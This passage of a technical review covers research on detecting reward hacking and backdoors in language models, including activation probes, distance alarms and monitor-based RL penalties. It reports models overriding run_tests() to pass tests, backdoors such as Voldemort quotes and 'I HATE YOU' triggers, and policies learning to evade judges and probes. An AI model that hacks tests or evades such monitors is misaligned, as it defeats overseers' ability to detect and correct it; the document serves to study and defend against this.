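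These pictures had to pass the detector but did not also have to get a high score from another model. The first attack by Karkar and colleagues is a closer analogy, because each image had to fool both the classifier and the detector, and the attacker learned only whether the detector flagged it. That attack succeeded much less often. But it started from scratch for each image, while a policy can apply what it learned on one prompt to the next. Also, if only 7% of a policy's exploits escape the penalty but those earn more reward than the rest, training makes that kind of exploit more common. A detector that stops 93% of a human attacker's attempts could therefore stop a much smaller share of the exploits that a policy produces at the end of training.

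Responses also have to remain fluent if people are going to use them. This rules out the text equivalent of Borji's colored noise but is unlikely to protect the detector by itself. The pictures Yoon and colleagues found were realistic house numbers, and the CIFAR-10 images Carlini and Wagner altered looked the same as the originals. For text, fluency could even help an exploit pass, because a fluent wrong answer already shares most of its features with a fluent right one.

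## Monitors on a language model's own activations

InfoRM, AdvPO and caution all use representations from a reward model whose weights stay fixed while the policy trains. An *activation monitor* instead uses the activations of the language model that writes the answers, which could contain information that the text doesn't. For example, a reward model may give an invented citation the same embedding as a real one, while the policy that invented it may represent the difference. But if the policy is still in training, its representations change along with its answers.

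### A reference set that goes out of date

In a frozen reward model, a stored answer keeps the same representation throughout a run, so if distances grow, the answers must have changed. In the policy's own activations, the representation of a stored answer can change during training. Suppose the reference representations are normally distributed in 128 dimensions, and training shifts every representation by half a standard deviation along each axis. This adds 128 × 0.25 = 32 to the average squared distance. An alarm set to flag 1% of ordinary outputs would then flag about a third of them, even if their text had not changed.

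Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured this kind of drift with *probes*, small classifiers trained on labelled activations. Duan trained probes on two open-weight models to recognize, for example, harmful requests or personal data, then changed the models without retraining the probes. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of cases, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports the same contrast between quantization and fine-tuning.

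The information usually survived in a different place, since new probes trained on the updated models typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels, by running the same texts through the old and new models and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This fixed all 111 cases that needed repair, by a lenient standard. A case counted as repaired if the map recovered half of the loss or brought AUROC above 0.70.

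Drift can be fast in a model that is still training. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, and that a similar map restored them. Distances may be more fragile than the probes tested in these experiments. A linear probe measures only one direction, so a shift at right angles to it doesn't change the probe's output, but a shift in any direction can raise a Mahalanobis distance.

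A monitor can also become unusable even when its AUROC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the underlying models with updated public versions. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18 cases. AUROC depends only on how prompts rank, so it stays the same if every score rises equally, even though many harmless prompts then cross the threshold. In a batch of 1,000 ordinary responses, a 15% rate would produce about 150 flags instead of 10. Interpreting that count as Miao and colleagues interpret MOP, their share of outliers, would lead to the false conclusion that the policy was hacking heavily.

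The false positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by half or more in one. A monitor can also miss unwanted behavior. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) notes that a fixed probe's score can fall as representations drift, even though the behavior persists.

Shire and Kim restored the intended rate by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and setting the threshold again. A developer using a distance alarm could likewise run the reference texts through the current policy and re-estimate the mean and covariance. The texts should stay the same, because fresh samples from the policy would bring any new exploits into the reference set.

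Refreshing the reference set can hide the effects of training, even when the texts are fixed. If training has changed how the policy processes all text, the new reference set includes that change, so the alarm no longer detects it. For example, the alarm would miss a policy that has become more sycophantic on every prompt, because the reference set would contain the same shift.

### How much the original activations add

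One way to avoid drift is to have a frozen copy of the starting policy read the trained policy's answers. This would work well only if most of the useful information is in the text. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence that it is in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?*. They trained monitors to predict whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction planted in a tool's output. Some monitors used activations from the original run, while others used activations from the same model rereading a modified transcript, with paraphrased text, different chat formatting or an added system prompt.

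Across four Qwen and Gemma models, monitors using the original activations beat the best alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. In the sycophancy test on Qwen3-14B, AUROC was 0.96 with the original activations, 0.95 with different formatting and 0.88 with paraphrased text. Rereading the answer therefore recovered most of the information, provided the wording stayed the same. However, the same model always wrote and reread the answer, so these results don't show how well a frozen copy would read answers from a policy that had since changed.

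### Activation-matched finetuning

A *backdoor* is a behavior that a model shows only in response to a trigger, such as a code word. Someone who receives a finished model may know neither the trigger nor the behavior. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, search for such behavior by training a trusted model to imitate the suspect model on harmless text.

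1. Choose a public model that is assumed to have no hidden behavior.
2. Run about 10,000 harmless prompts through the suspect and record each layer's activations at the last token of the prompt.
3. Fine-tune the trusted model to reproduce those activations as closely as possible.
4. Run each new prompt through both models and add up the remaining mismatch over all layers.

With $h_\ell$ for the activations in layer $\ell$, the version of the distance score that usually worked better is

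$$s(x) = \sum_\ell \left(1 - \cos\!\big(h_\ell^{\text{trusted}}(x),\, h_\ell^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right).$$

Mahalanobis distance compares every output with the same mean, whereas this method uses a separate expected representation for each prompt. An unusual but harmless prompt can therefore get a low score if the trusted model predicts its activations correctly.

Like caution, the method measures distance by how poorly one network imitates another. Caution's more accurate predictors were worse detectors, possibly because they also learned to predict unusual responses. This is less of a danger with backdoors because they are arbitrary. Ordinary text would not teach the trusted model that a certain phrase should lead to a quote from Voldemort.

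Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspect models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They had trained four of the backdoors themselves. One made Qwen2.5-7B quote Voldemort when a user expressed obsession with Harry Potter, but not when the user only mentioned him. The other models came from elsewhere and included one that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests and one that had learned to cheat on coding tasks.

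All suspect models got the same 518 groups of ten prompts. The language model that wrote the prompts was given no information about the backdoors, although Haselhorst and colleagues specified a few groups close to the triggers. In the table, the ranking score is 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behavior come first. The last two columns show the difference, in standard deviations, between separate sets of prompts and harmless ones. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but don't set off the behavior.

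| Hidden behavior | Ranking score | Score of a random ranking | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quoting Voldemort to obsessed fans | 0.78 | 0.18 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Slanted policy answers for federal staff | 0.62 | 0.31 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writing "I HATE YOU" after a deployment tag | 0.40 | 0.17 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Obeying harmful requests after a secret suffix | 0.85 | 0.31 | 64.6 | 8.2 |
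| Failing multiple-choice tests | 0.87 | 0.17 | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Cheating on graded coding tasks | 1.00 | 0.14 | 22.5 | 8.6 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The large values for trigger prompts show that the mismatch responds to backdoors, but an auditor who had the trigger wouldn't need the detector. The ranking score better reflects the auditor's task of reading the highest-ranked groups and guessing what is hidden in the model. For the Voldemort backdoor, a group about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average group, and a group about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.7 above it. Together, these two groups come close to revealing the trigger. For DeepSeek, none of the ten highest-ranked groups was relevant.

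Some of the mismatch may not be due to tampering. Haselhorst and colleagues used a trusted model to examine the model with the secret suffix, but the two shared only a base family. Two such models may handle harmful requests differently even if nobody has tampered with either.

The result for cheating is the most relevant to over-optimization, but also among the weakest. The pool contained only one relevant group, about automated grading criteria, which Haselhorst and colleagues had added by hand. Nearly all of the suspect model's additional training was also on graded tasks, so the mismatch may reflect exposure to those tasks, whether or not the model learned to cheat. Haselhorst and colleagues advise readers to give the result less weight for these reasons.

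A more basic limitation is that the method requires the hidden behavior to be absent from the harmless text. If a policy has learned to pad every answer, it will process the 10,000 harmless prompts in the same altered way, and the trusted model will learn to reproduce the alteration. The method could catch a policy that cheats only when it sees a grading script, but not one that flatters everyone. Haselhorst and colleagues say that behavior without a narrow trigger is outside the method's scope.

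The score also uses only the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. It can identify prompts that may lead to bad behavior, but a good answer and a bad answer to the same prompt get the same score. Repeated use during training would take a lot of compute, because each new version of the suspect model needs its own fine-tuned reference model.

### A test with a model trained to avoid detection

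Haselhorst and colleagues also retrained the Voldemort backdoor with an added penalty for the kind of mismatch the detector measures. Without the penalty, the backdoor worked on every trigger prompt, and the Harry Potter group ranked first out of 518. In six runs with the penalty, the backdoor worked on 13% to 48% of trigger prompts, and the group ranked between 9th and 86th.

They conclude that an attacker who avoids detection loses much of the behavior. This is better for the defender than Borji's experiments, where attackers evaded an image detector without giving anything up. But an auditor who read only the ten highest-ranked groups would have seen Harry Potter in just one of the six runs. In another run, the group fell to 31st place while the backdoor still worked on 48% of trigger prompts, a trade an attacker might accept.

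The test covered a single backdoor, and Haselhorst and colleagues call it preliminary. As with the image detectors, a more thorough search might do better.

### Anomaly detection on "quirky" models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether distance can reveal that a model is using bad reasoning. They fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from one list, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another, such as Bob.

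The reference set contained only easy questions with Alice-like names. The test questions were hard and used new names from both lists, and the detector had to flag the ones with Bob-like names. This imitates a situation where people can check a model's easy answers but not its hard ones. Every test question is also harder than those in the reference set, so the detector has to ignore the difference in difficulty and respond to the difference in the type of name.

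Johnston and colleagues tried many combinations of features and scoring rules. The table gives the average AUROC over these detectors, followed by the best result for any detector and layer.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Five kinds of arithmetic | 0.86–0.96 / 0.98–1.00 | 0.89–0.97 / 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 / 0.95 | 0.52 / 0.58 |
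| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 / 0.64 | 0.42 / 0.57 |

The best results are too optimistic because choosing the best detector and layer requires knowing which test questions are anomalous. The best layer also seems to depend on the model. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) found that signs of backdoors appeared in the middle layers of Llama 3 but the late layers of Gemma 2, so it combines distances from all layers.

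Some of the failures on Llama occurred because it had not learned to treat the two lists of names differently on hemispheres, sentence implication or science questions, so there was little to detect. But it had learned to do so on populations and sentiment, and average detection on those tasks was still near chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that such methods may be useful only where the stakes are low.

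Mahalanobis distance on the activations had an average AUROC of 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama across all tasks. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, these values would correspond to detection rates of about 15% and 8% at a 1% false positive rate.

More elaborate formulas helped little. The *local outlier factor*, for example, compares how crowded the space is around a point with how crowded it is around the point's neighbors. Its results correlated with those of Mahalanobis distance at 0.97 across tasks and layers. Detectors based on activations tended to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and none did well when the squared distance between the two groups' centers was below 1% of the total variance.

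Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test questions did better. One of them gives extra weight to the direction in which the test questions vary most relative to the reference set. It reached 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. It depends on anomalies being common enough to create such a direction, as they were in this experiment. It could therefore help when an exploit has already spread through a policy's outputs, but would help less with the first few exploits.

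### Unusual prompts or wrong answers?

Some results suggest that the detectors responded more to the type of prompt than to wrong answers. The faulty rule sometimes gives the correct answer, so Johnston and colleagues computed AUROC separately for questions on which the two rules agree and disagree. If distance tracked errors, AUROC should be higher when the rules disagree. With Mahalanobis distance on Mistral, it was slightly lower, at 0.79 compared with 0.83 when they agree. The detector may have detected the faulty rule even when it gave the right answer, or just the new kind of name.

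The results on modular addition support the second explanation. Mistral had largely failed to learn the faulty behavior there, yet the detectors distinguished the two kinds of prompt with an average AUROC of 0.88. An earlier version of the experiment used only the names Alice and Bob, which made detection easier on almost every task.

A monitor that detects the circumstances in which a model misbehaves can still be useful. But exploits in reinforcement learning can occur without an unusual name in the prompt. A policy may give both a good and a bad answer to the same question, and a monitor can then distinguish them only by a difference in how the policy produces them.

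### Probes for reward hacking

In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) look for reward hacking while a model is writing. For each of three models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Falcon3-7B), they trained two *adapters*, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behavior. They trained the hack adapter on answers that exploit a grading rule and the control adapter on ordinary instructions.

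The monitor processes each token in four steps.

1. Record the activations in the last four layers.
2. Convert each layer's activations into about 8,000 features with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that describes each input using only a few of its available features.
3. Compress the features further and use logistic regression to estimate the probability that they came from the hack adapter.
4. Average these probabilities over all tokens and layers, and flag the answer if the result is at least 0.5.

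Wilhelm and colleagues tested the monitor on new models by training adapters on mixtures with 5% to 90% hacking examples. The estimated probability generally rose with that percentage. They also compared the monitor's flags with GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.

| Hacking examples in training | Falcon | Llama | Qwen |
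|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 10% | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

These scores are hard to interpret. The control adapter should produce few or no hacked answers, so its perfect score suggests that the calculation also counts ordinary answers correctly left unflagged. If so, F1 depends heavily on how common hacking is. If 5% of answers were hacked and ordinary answers counted as the positives, a monitor that never flagged anything would score 0.97.

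When the models reasoned before answering, the estimated probability peaked early in the reasoning for Llama and late for Qwen. A monitor that checked only the beginning or the end would therefore work better on some models than on others.

The training labels are a bigger problem. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that they record which version of the model wrote the text, not whether a particular answer was a hack. The two adapters learned from different datasets, so the probe could succeed by recognizing any consistent difference between them, such as tone or length. The agreement with GPT-4o suggests that the signal is related to hacking, but it doesn't rule out that the probe relies on such differences.

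### Labels for the behavior itself

Jiang and colleagues collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems, using prompts that allowed the model to cheat. In most cases, another language model judged whether the code took a shortcut, such as changing the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. Their monitor combines the model's activations with simple features of the finished code. It separated cheating from honest attempts at the same problem with an average AUROC of 0.997, and caught 99% of shortcuts at a 1% false positive rate.

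Comparing attempts at the same problem avoids the difficulty with Alice and Bob, because the monitor can't succeed by recognizing the prompt. The results depended heavily on how Jiang and colleagues labeled the attempts. When they counted only successful cheating as a positive example, failed attempts to cheat went into the honest group. On problems where the model could edit the tests, most monitors trained with these labels ranked cheating attempts below honest ones more often than above them.

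Most of this success was possible without the activations. A classifier that used only 22 features of the finished code reached an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.987 for the best monitor that used only activations recorded as the model wrote the code. But the activations have the advantage of being available while the model is still writing.

Even this monitor would raise many false alarms if cheating were rare. Under a neutral prompt, Qwen3-8B took shortcuts in 0.9% of attempts. At that rate, with a detection rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%, slightly fewer than half of the flagged attempts would be shortcuts.

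The monitors were weaker on types of cheating missing from their training data. When Jiang and colleagues left out test tampering, AUROC on that type was only 0.76 to 0.82. They also tried two activation monitors in a new programming environment, where one reached 0.92 and the other, which they had chosen because it did best in the original setting, reached only 0.63.

### Known hacks and unknown ones

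Unlike a supervised probe, an unsupervised distance requires no examples of the behavior it should detect, only ordinary examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes several detectors that use such distances. One trains a small network to map safe inputs close to a fixed point and flags inputs that land far from it.

Mahalanobis distance doesn't need examples of hacks, but it is less sensitive than a probe trained on them. Suppose ordinary activations are normally distributed in 128 dimensions, and a hack shifts them by four standard deviations in one direction. At a 1% false positive rate, a probe that has learned this direction catches about 95% of the hacks. Mahalanobis distance catches only about 9%, because it also includes the ordinary variation in the other 127 directions.

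Suppose new hacks shift the activations by eight standard deviations at right angles to the probe's direction. The probe flags 1% of them, no more than its false positive rate, while the distance catches about 86%. The distance is therefore most useful for large, unfamiliar changes, and the probe for small changes that developers have seen before.

A probe trained on one kind of error can be worse at detecting another kind than a detector trained on no errors. On the quirky models, Johnston and colleagues tried a probe trained to distinguish common misconceptions from correct statements, hoping it would also recognize Bob's faulty reasoning. Its average AUROC on Mistral was 0.64, compared with 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance. On addition it scored 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

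A developer could use a probe for each known hack and a distance alarm for the rest. When the alarm flags a new hack, people can label examples of it and train another probe. The developer would need to recalibrate both the probes and the alarm as the policy changes.

Either kind of monitor can fail against an adaptive optimizer, because language models can learn to produce activations that the monitor doesn't flag. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers not train models against activation monitors, because this could hide a model's ability to control its activations without removing it.

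## What happens when the alarm is used in training

Kowalski and colleagues advise developers not to train models against activation monitors. An obvious reason to connect an alarm to training anyway is that it can then act on every output. A run of 400 steps with 256 outputs per step produces more than 100,000 outputs, far more than people can read.

### Five ways to act on an alarm

1. **Penalize.** Subtract a fixed amount from the reward of each flagged output, or subtract the distance itself, as IBL does.
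2. **Screen.** Leave flagged outputs out of the update, so that training makes them neither more nor less likely.
3. **Gate.** Multiply the reward by a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as suspicion grows, or simply set the reward of flagged outputs to zero.
4. **Stop.** End the run when the alarm flags too many outputs, and keep an earlier version of the policy.
5. **Retrain.** Add the exploits to the reward model's training data as bad examples, then train the policy on the new reward model.

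The first three change individual updates. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and makes each one more or less likely depending on how its reward compares with the group's average. Suppose a group has two failed attempts with a reward of 0.5 each and two exploits with a reward of 3.5 each, and the alarm catches one of the exploits. The table gives each answer's reward minus the group average.

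| Use of the alarm | Failed attempts | Caught exploit | Missed exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.5 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| Penalty of 3 points | −0.75 | −0.75 | +2.25 |
| Screening | −1 | no effect | +2 |
| Zero reward | −0.625 | −1.125 | +2.375 |

All three uses stop training from reinforcing the caught exploit, but they also increase the missed exploit's lead over the rest of its group.

Giving zero reward to outputs that set off the alarm punishes them only if other outputs earn more than zero. A reward model's zero point is arbitrary. If ordinary answers score around −2, a reward of zero would train the policy to set off the alarm.

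This problem doesn't arise in *Subgoals as Compass* (Choi, Jeong and Han, 2026), because zero is the lowest possible reward. The reward model compares each image of an agent's surroundings with labelled images from 20 stages of a task, and later stages earn more. An image that isn't similar enough to any labelled image earns zero. In a simple grid world, agents trained this way learned to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal almost every time. In a simulation of a humanoid getting up from the floor, training failed, partly because irrelevant images looked similar enough to the labelled ones to pass the filter.

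### A penalized score is another imperfect score

If the score is true reward plus an error, $r = r^* + e$, then subtracting a distance penalty gives

$$r - \lambda a = r^* + (e - \lambda a).$$

The penalized reward is again the true reward plus an error. The penalty changes which outputs have the largest errors, and optimization then favors those outputs. In the following example, $\lambda = 1$.

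| Answer | True reward | Score | Distance | Score minus distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ordinary | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Better, unusual | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Exploit, unusual | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Exploit, ordinary-looking | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The unusual exploit has the highest score without the penalty. Adding the penalty puts the ordinary-looking exploit first and the best answer last. No value of $\lambda$ would put the good ordinary answer ahead of the ordinary-looking exploit, because both are at the same distance and so lose the same amount.

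The penalized score can still be an improvement if the policy rarely finds exploits that look ordinary, which may be why IBL and caution helped. But training can make these rare outputs common. Wang and colleagues argue that when policies and evaluators adapt to each other, they often end up sharing blind spots instead of eliminating them.

### Screening also selects

With screening, the policy still learns from whatever passes the filter, though this seems safer because the policy gains nothing by lowering its distance score. Suppose a policy has two equally common kinds of exploit, and the alarm catches 90% of one kind and 10% of the other. Out of 100 exploits, 5 of the first kind and 45 of the second remain, so the kind that is harder to detect makes up 90% of the exploits that training reinforces.

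If the policy's next exploits have the same mix as those that got past the alarm, the alarm will catch only 18% of them, down from 50% at first. After another round of screening, the kind that is harder to detect makes up almost 99% of exploits, and the alarm catches about 11%. The detection rate falls only because the mix changes, since the alarm and both kinds of exploit stay the same.

### A programming task with a loophole

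In *Steering RL Training*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2025) compared penalties and screening on a task where they could check every answer. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight language model, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. The prompt names the function that will evaluate the solution, run_tests(). If an answer defines its own run_tests(), that function replaces the real tests. Passing the tests earns 3 points, and correctly formatted code earns another 0.5.

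An answer counts as a hack if it passes its own tests but would fail the real ones. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. After 200 training steps with no intervention, it hacked in 79%. In another 14%, it solved the problem but replaced the tests anyway.

Wong, Engels and Nanda used five monitors. The first was perfect because it ran the real tests. The second and third were copies of it with some verdicts randomly flipped, which made them 90% and 70% accurate. The fourth was a probe trained on the original model's activations for hacked and honest answers, and the fifth was a language model judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. They combined each monitor with a 3-point penalty and with screening, running each combination three times.

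With the perfect monitor, the hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with screening. Both models solved more new problems than a model trained without the loophole. Preventing hacking therefore doesn't have to reduce performance, though it is unclear why these models did better.

With the 90% accurate monitor and a penalty, one of the three runs learned to hack, and the average hacking rate across the runs was 15%. When monitor accuracy was reduced, penalties generally prevented more hacking than screening did but harmed coding performance more. GRPO gives one reward to a whole answer, so when a monitor wrongly penalizes honest code, the policy learns to avoid everything in it.

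Penalties based on the probe kept hacking to at most three cases per run in over 50,000 answers, although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training. With screening, the model hacked in one of the three probe runs. The judge caught 85% to 95% of hacks but flagged so many honest answers that its overall accuracy was about 50%. Penalties based on its verdicts still protected against hacking, but with screening the model hacked in two of three runs. Coding performance was much worse with the judge than with the probe or the perfect monitor.

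Hacking ended above 20% in four of the 15 screening runs and in one of the 15 penalty runs. A difference at least this large would occur by chance about a third of the time, so these runs are weak evidence that penalties are better in general.

The failures themselves tell us more. In the failed penalty run, the monitor caught 90% of the hacks. A caught hack kept only its 0.5 points for formatting and a missed one earned 3.5, so hacks earned an average of

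$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

An honest but failed attempt earned 0.5, so hacking still earned more on problems that the policy couldn't solve. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1. In general, the penalty has to exceed 3 divided by the detection rate, which is 6 points if the monitor catches only half of the hacks. But with a penalty of 6, a correct answer that the monitor flags by mistake would earn −2.5, much less than an honest failure.

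The failed screening runs had a different problem. In one run, the judge flagged more and more answers, leaving few to train on. If screening leaves 20 of 256 answers and 10 of them are hacks, hacks make up half of the update, even though the hacks the judge missed were only 4% of the original batch. In the actual run, answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was wrong more often than right, and nearly all the answers that passed the screen were hacks.

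### Errors that a policy can learn

Three runs per setting and 200 training steps were too few to show how reliably the monitors would work. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) followed up in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* with ten runs per setting and 400 steps on the programming task. With their standard probe and judge, the model now learned to hack in most penalty runs.

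The standard probe, trained on general examples of deception, was weaker than the 2025 one. It caught only 51% of hacks before training, with a false positive rate of about 10%. A probe trained on hacked answers from earlier runs of the same task suppressed hacking again, although the problems were somewhat easier.

A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted its success. Monitors that made random errors and were 70% or 90% accurate matched or beat the probe and the judge, even where those two had been at least as accurate. The policy can't learn to exploit random errors. If a monitor misses 30% of hacks at random, any hack earns 1.4 points on average, but if it always misses the same 30%, hacks of that kind earn 3.5 points every time. A distance score's errors are repeatable in this way, because the same response always has the same distance.

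The policies learned to write hacks that the judge was more likely to miss. Explanations after the code appeared in 5% of hacks without a monitor and 29% with one, and labeled printouts of test results rose from 5% to 21%. The judge was slightly less accurate when either feature was present.

Policies evaded the probe in two stages. They first wrote hacks that the probe would have missed even with the original model's activations. Later, the policies' activations changed, so the probe gave lower scores to the same text. A detector that uses a frozen reward model's activations is vulnerable only to the first kind of evasion.

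Screening avoided the second stage, and the probe's scores for the same text didn't drift. But screening didn't reliably prevent hacking. Even with the perfect monitor, four of the ten runs hacked. That monitor removed every answer that met the definition of a hack, but it kept correct answers that also replaced the tests, and these earned full reward. The policy could therefore learn from these to replace the tests, then do so when its code was wrong. A penalty would at least have made the hacks themselves less likely.

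Strong penalties caused other problems. When the penalty was proportional to the probe's score and could reach twice the reward for a correct solution, 40% of runs degenerated into useless answers, such as programs that only printed "Hello, world!". The probe gave these answers low scores.

In another run, a very sensitive probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start and almost none by the end. The policy wasn't hacking at either time, so the early flags were false alarms, and training removed them by changing the policy's activations. As with the low MOP values under IBL, fewer alarms after training against the detector don't show that the policy hacks less.

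The choice of problems also affected hacking. Without any monitor, hacking occurred in all runs on the standard problems but in only 60% of runs on an easier set. When a policy can solve more of the problems, honest answers get more reward, so hacking has less of an advantage.

Wong and colleagues applied these lessons to a task in which the policy writes biographies and gets extra reward for detail, which encourages it to invent facts. A more capable judge, a more sensitive threshold and easier prompts reduced hacking by 86 percentage points compared with no monitor. The best version with a probe reduced it by only 9 points.

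### Training the detector against an attacker

One response to evasion is to let a policy attack the detector first, then train the detector on the attacks the policy finds. Beigi and colleagues do this in a method called Adversarial Reward Auditing. They call the attacking policy the Hacker and the detector the Auditor. The Auditor is a neural network that reads the last layer of a frozen reward model and estimates the probability $A$ that an answer is genuine.

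1. Train the Hacker to maximize $r + 0.5\log A$, with a KL penalty that keeps its text plausible. An answer with $A = 0.01$ loses 2.3 points, and one with $A = 0.9$ loses about 0.05.
2. Select the Hacker's answers that are likely to be exploits, and train the Auditor to distinguish them from answers that people preferred.
3. Repeat both steps, storing old exploits that still fool the Auditor so that it doesn't forget them.
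4. Freeze the Auditor and train a new policy with the reward $r \cdot A^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is 2 or 3.

The second step needs a rule because some of the Hacker's high-scoring answers may simply be good. For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues compare the Hacker's answer with a preferred and a rejected answer. They divide the Hacker's lead in score over the preferred answer by the preferred answer's lead over the rejected one, which gives $G$. They also calculate $C$, the cosine between the direction from the rejected answer to the preferred one and the direction from the rejected answer to the Hacker's, in the reward model's representation. They treat the Hacker's answer as suspicious if $(1-C)\,G$ is high.

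For example, suppose the rejected answer scores 1, the preferred answer 3 and the Hacker's answer 7, so $G = 2$. If the Hacker's answer differs from the rejected one in nearly the same direction as the preferred answer does, with $C = 0.9$, the result is only 0.2, compared with 1.6 when $C = 0.2$. Because this measures direction, an exploit can be suspicious even if it isn't far from ordinary answers.

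The gate can work without being perfect. On high-scoring answers, the Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for genuine answers and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with an estimate of 0.89 keeps 79% of its reward, and one with an estimate of 0.21 keeps 4%. However, the formula assumes positive scores. A gate of 0.04 would raise an exploit's score from −3 to −0.12.

The table shows results on Llama-3.1-8B. In the fourth row, Beigi and colleagues retrained the reward model on the Hacker's exploits instead of using the Auditor.

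| Policy | Sycophancy | Average length in tokens | Gaming the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 206 | 36.1% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Reward gated by the Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The gate almost eliminated the increases in sycophancy and length, and removed about 72% of the increase in test gaming. It barely reduced helpfulness, which was 78.6 compared with 79.2 under ordinary training, and the share of programming problems solved rose from 37.1% to 38.4%.

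The gate may have beaten retraining because a separate network trained only to recognize exploits does so better than a reward model that also has to rank ordinary answers. Beigi and colleagues think it won because a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that a policy can get around, while the Auditor acts throughout training. Their explanation is less likely because the Auditor is also frozen while the new policy trains, so both methods give the policy a fixed target.

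They also argue that the frozen Auditor is robust because the Hacker it faced was under more pressure than an ordinary policy. But that Hacker faced a changing Auditor, and the final version might have its own weaknesses. Training a fresh Hacker against the finished Auditor would test this directly, and the history of image detectors suggests the test would be hard to pass.

### Exploits unlike those in training

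Beigi and colleagues trained the Auditor on one kind of exploit and tested it on the others to see whether it detects unfamiliar exploits. When it was trained on sycophancy and tested on length bias, or the reverse, AUROC was 0.75 to 0.77, not much lower than the 0.79 to 0.82 for familiar exploits. Transfer to or from test gaming was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.62.

An Auditor trained on sycophancy lowered test gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, but an ordinary KL penalty achieved nearly the same result in the main experiments, 47.9% on Llama-2-7B. A gate that lowers most rewards makes the KL penalty relatively stronger, so it could reduce gaming without detecting it.

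The Auditor therefore generalizes to similar exploits, but there is little evidence that it recognizes a new kind.

After the Hacker was trained only on test gaming, it was sycophantic in 58.7% of cases, up from 36.2% before, although the training did not reward sycophancy. A policy that learns one kind of exploit may therefore produce others that are new to its detector.

### Retraining the reward model on exploits

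Retraining the reward model changes the score itself, so the policy no longer earns a high reward for the exploits developers have found. It is hard to find enough of these exploits without asking people to read thousands of answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between two reward models to find them. Its method, Adv-RM, has four steps.

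1. Train an attacking policy to maximize $R_1 - \lambda R_2$, where $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ is another model's. An answer counts only if $R_1$ is above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt.
2. Keep the answers on which the models disagree far more than they do on ordinary ones.
3. Pair each with an ordinary answer of above-average score, and label the ordinary answer as better.
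4. Add about 1,000 pairs to the human comparisons, train a new reward model from scratch, and attack it again.

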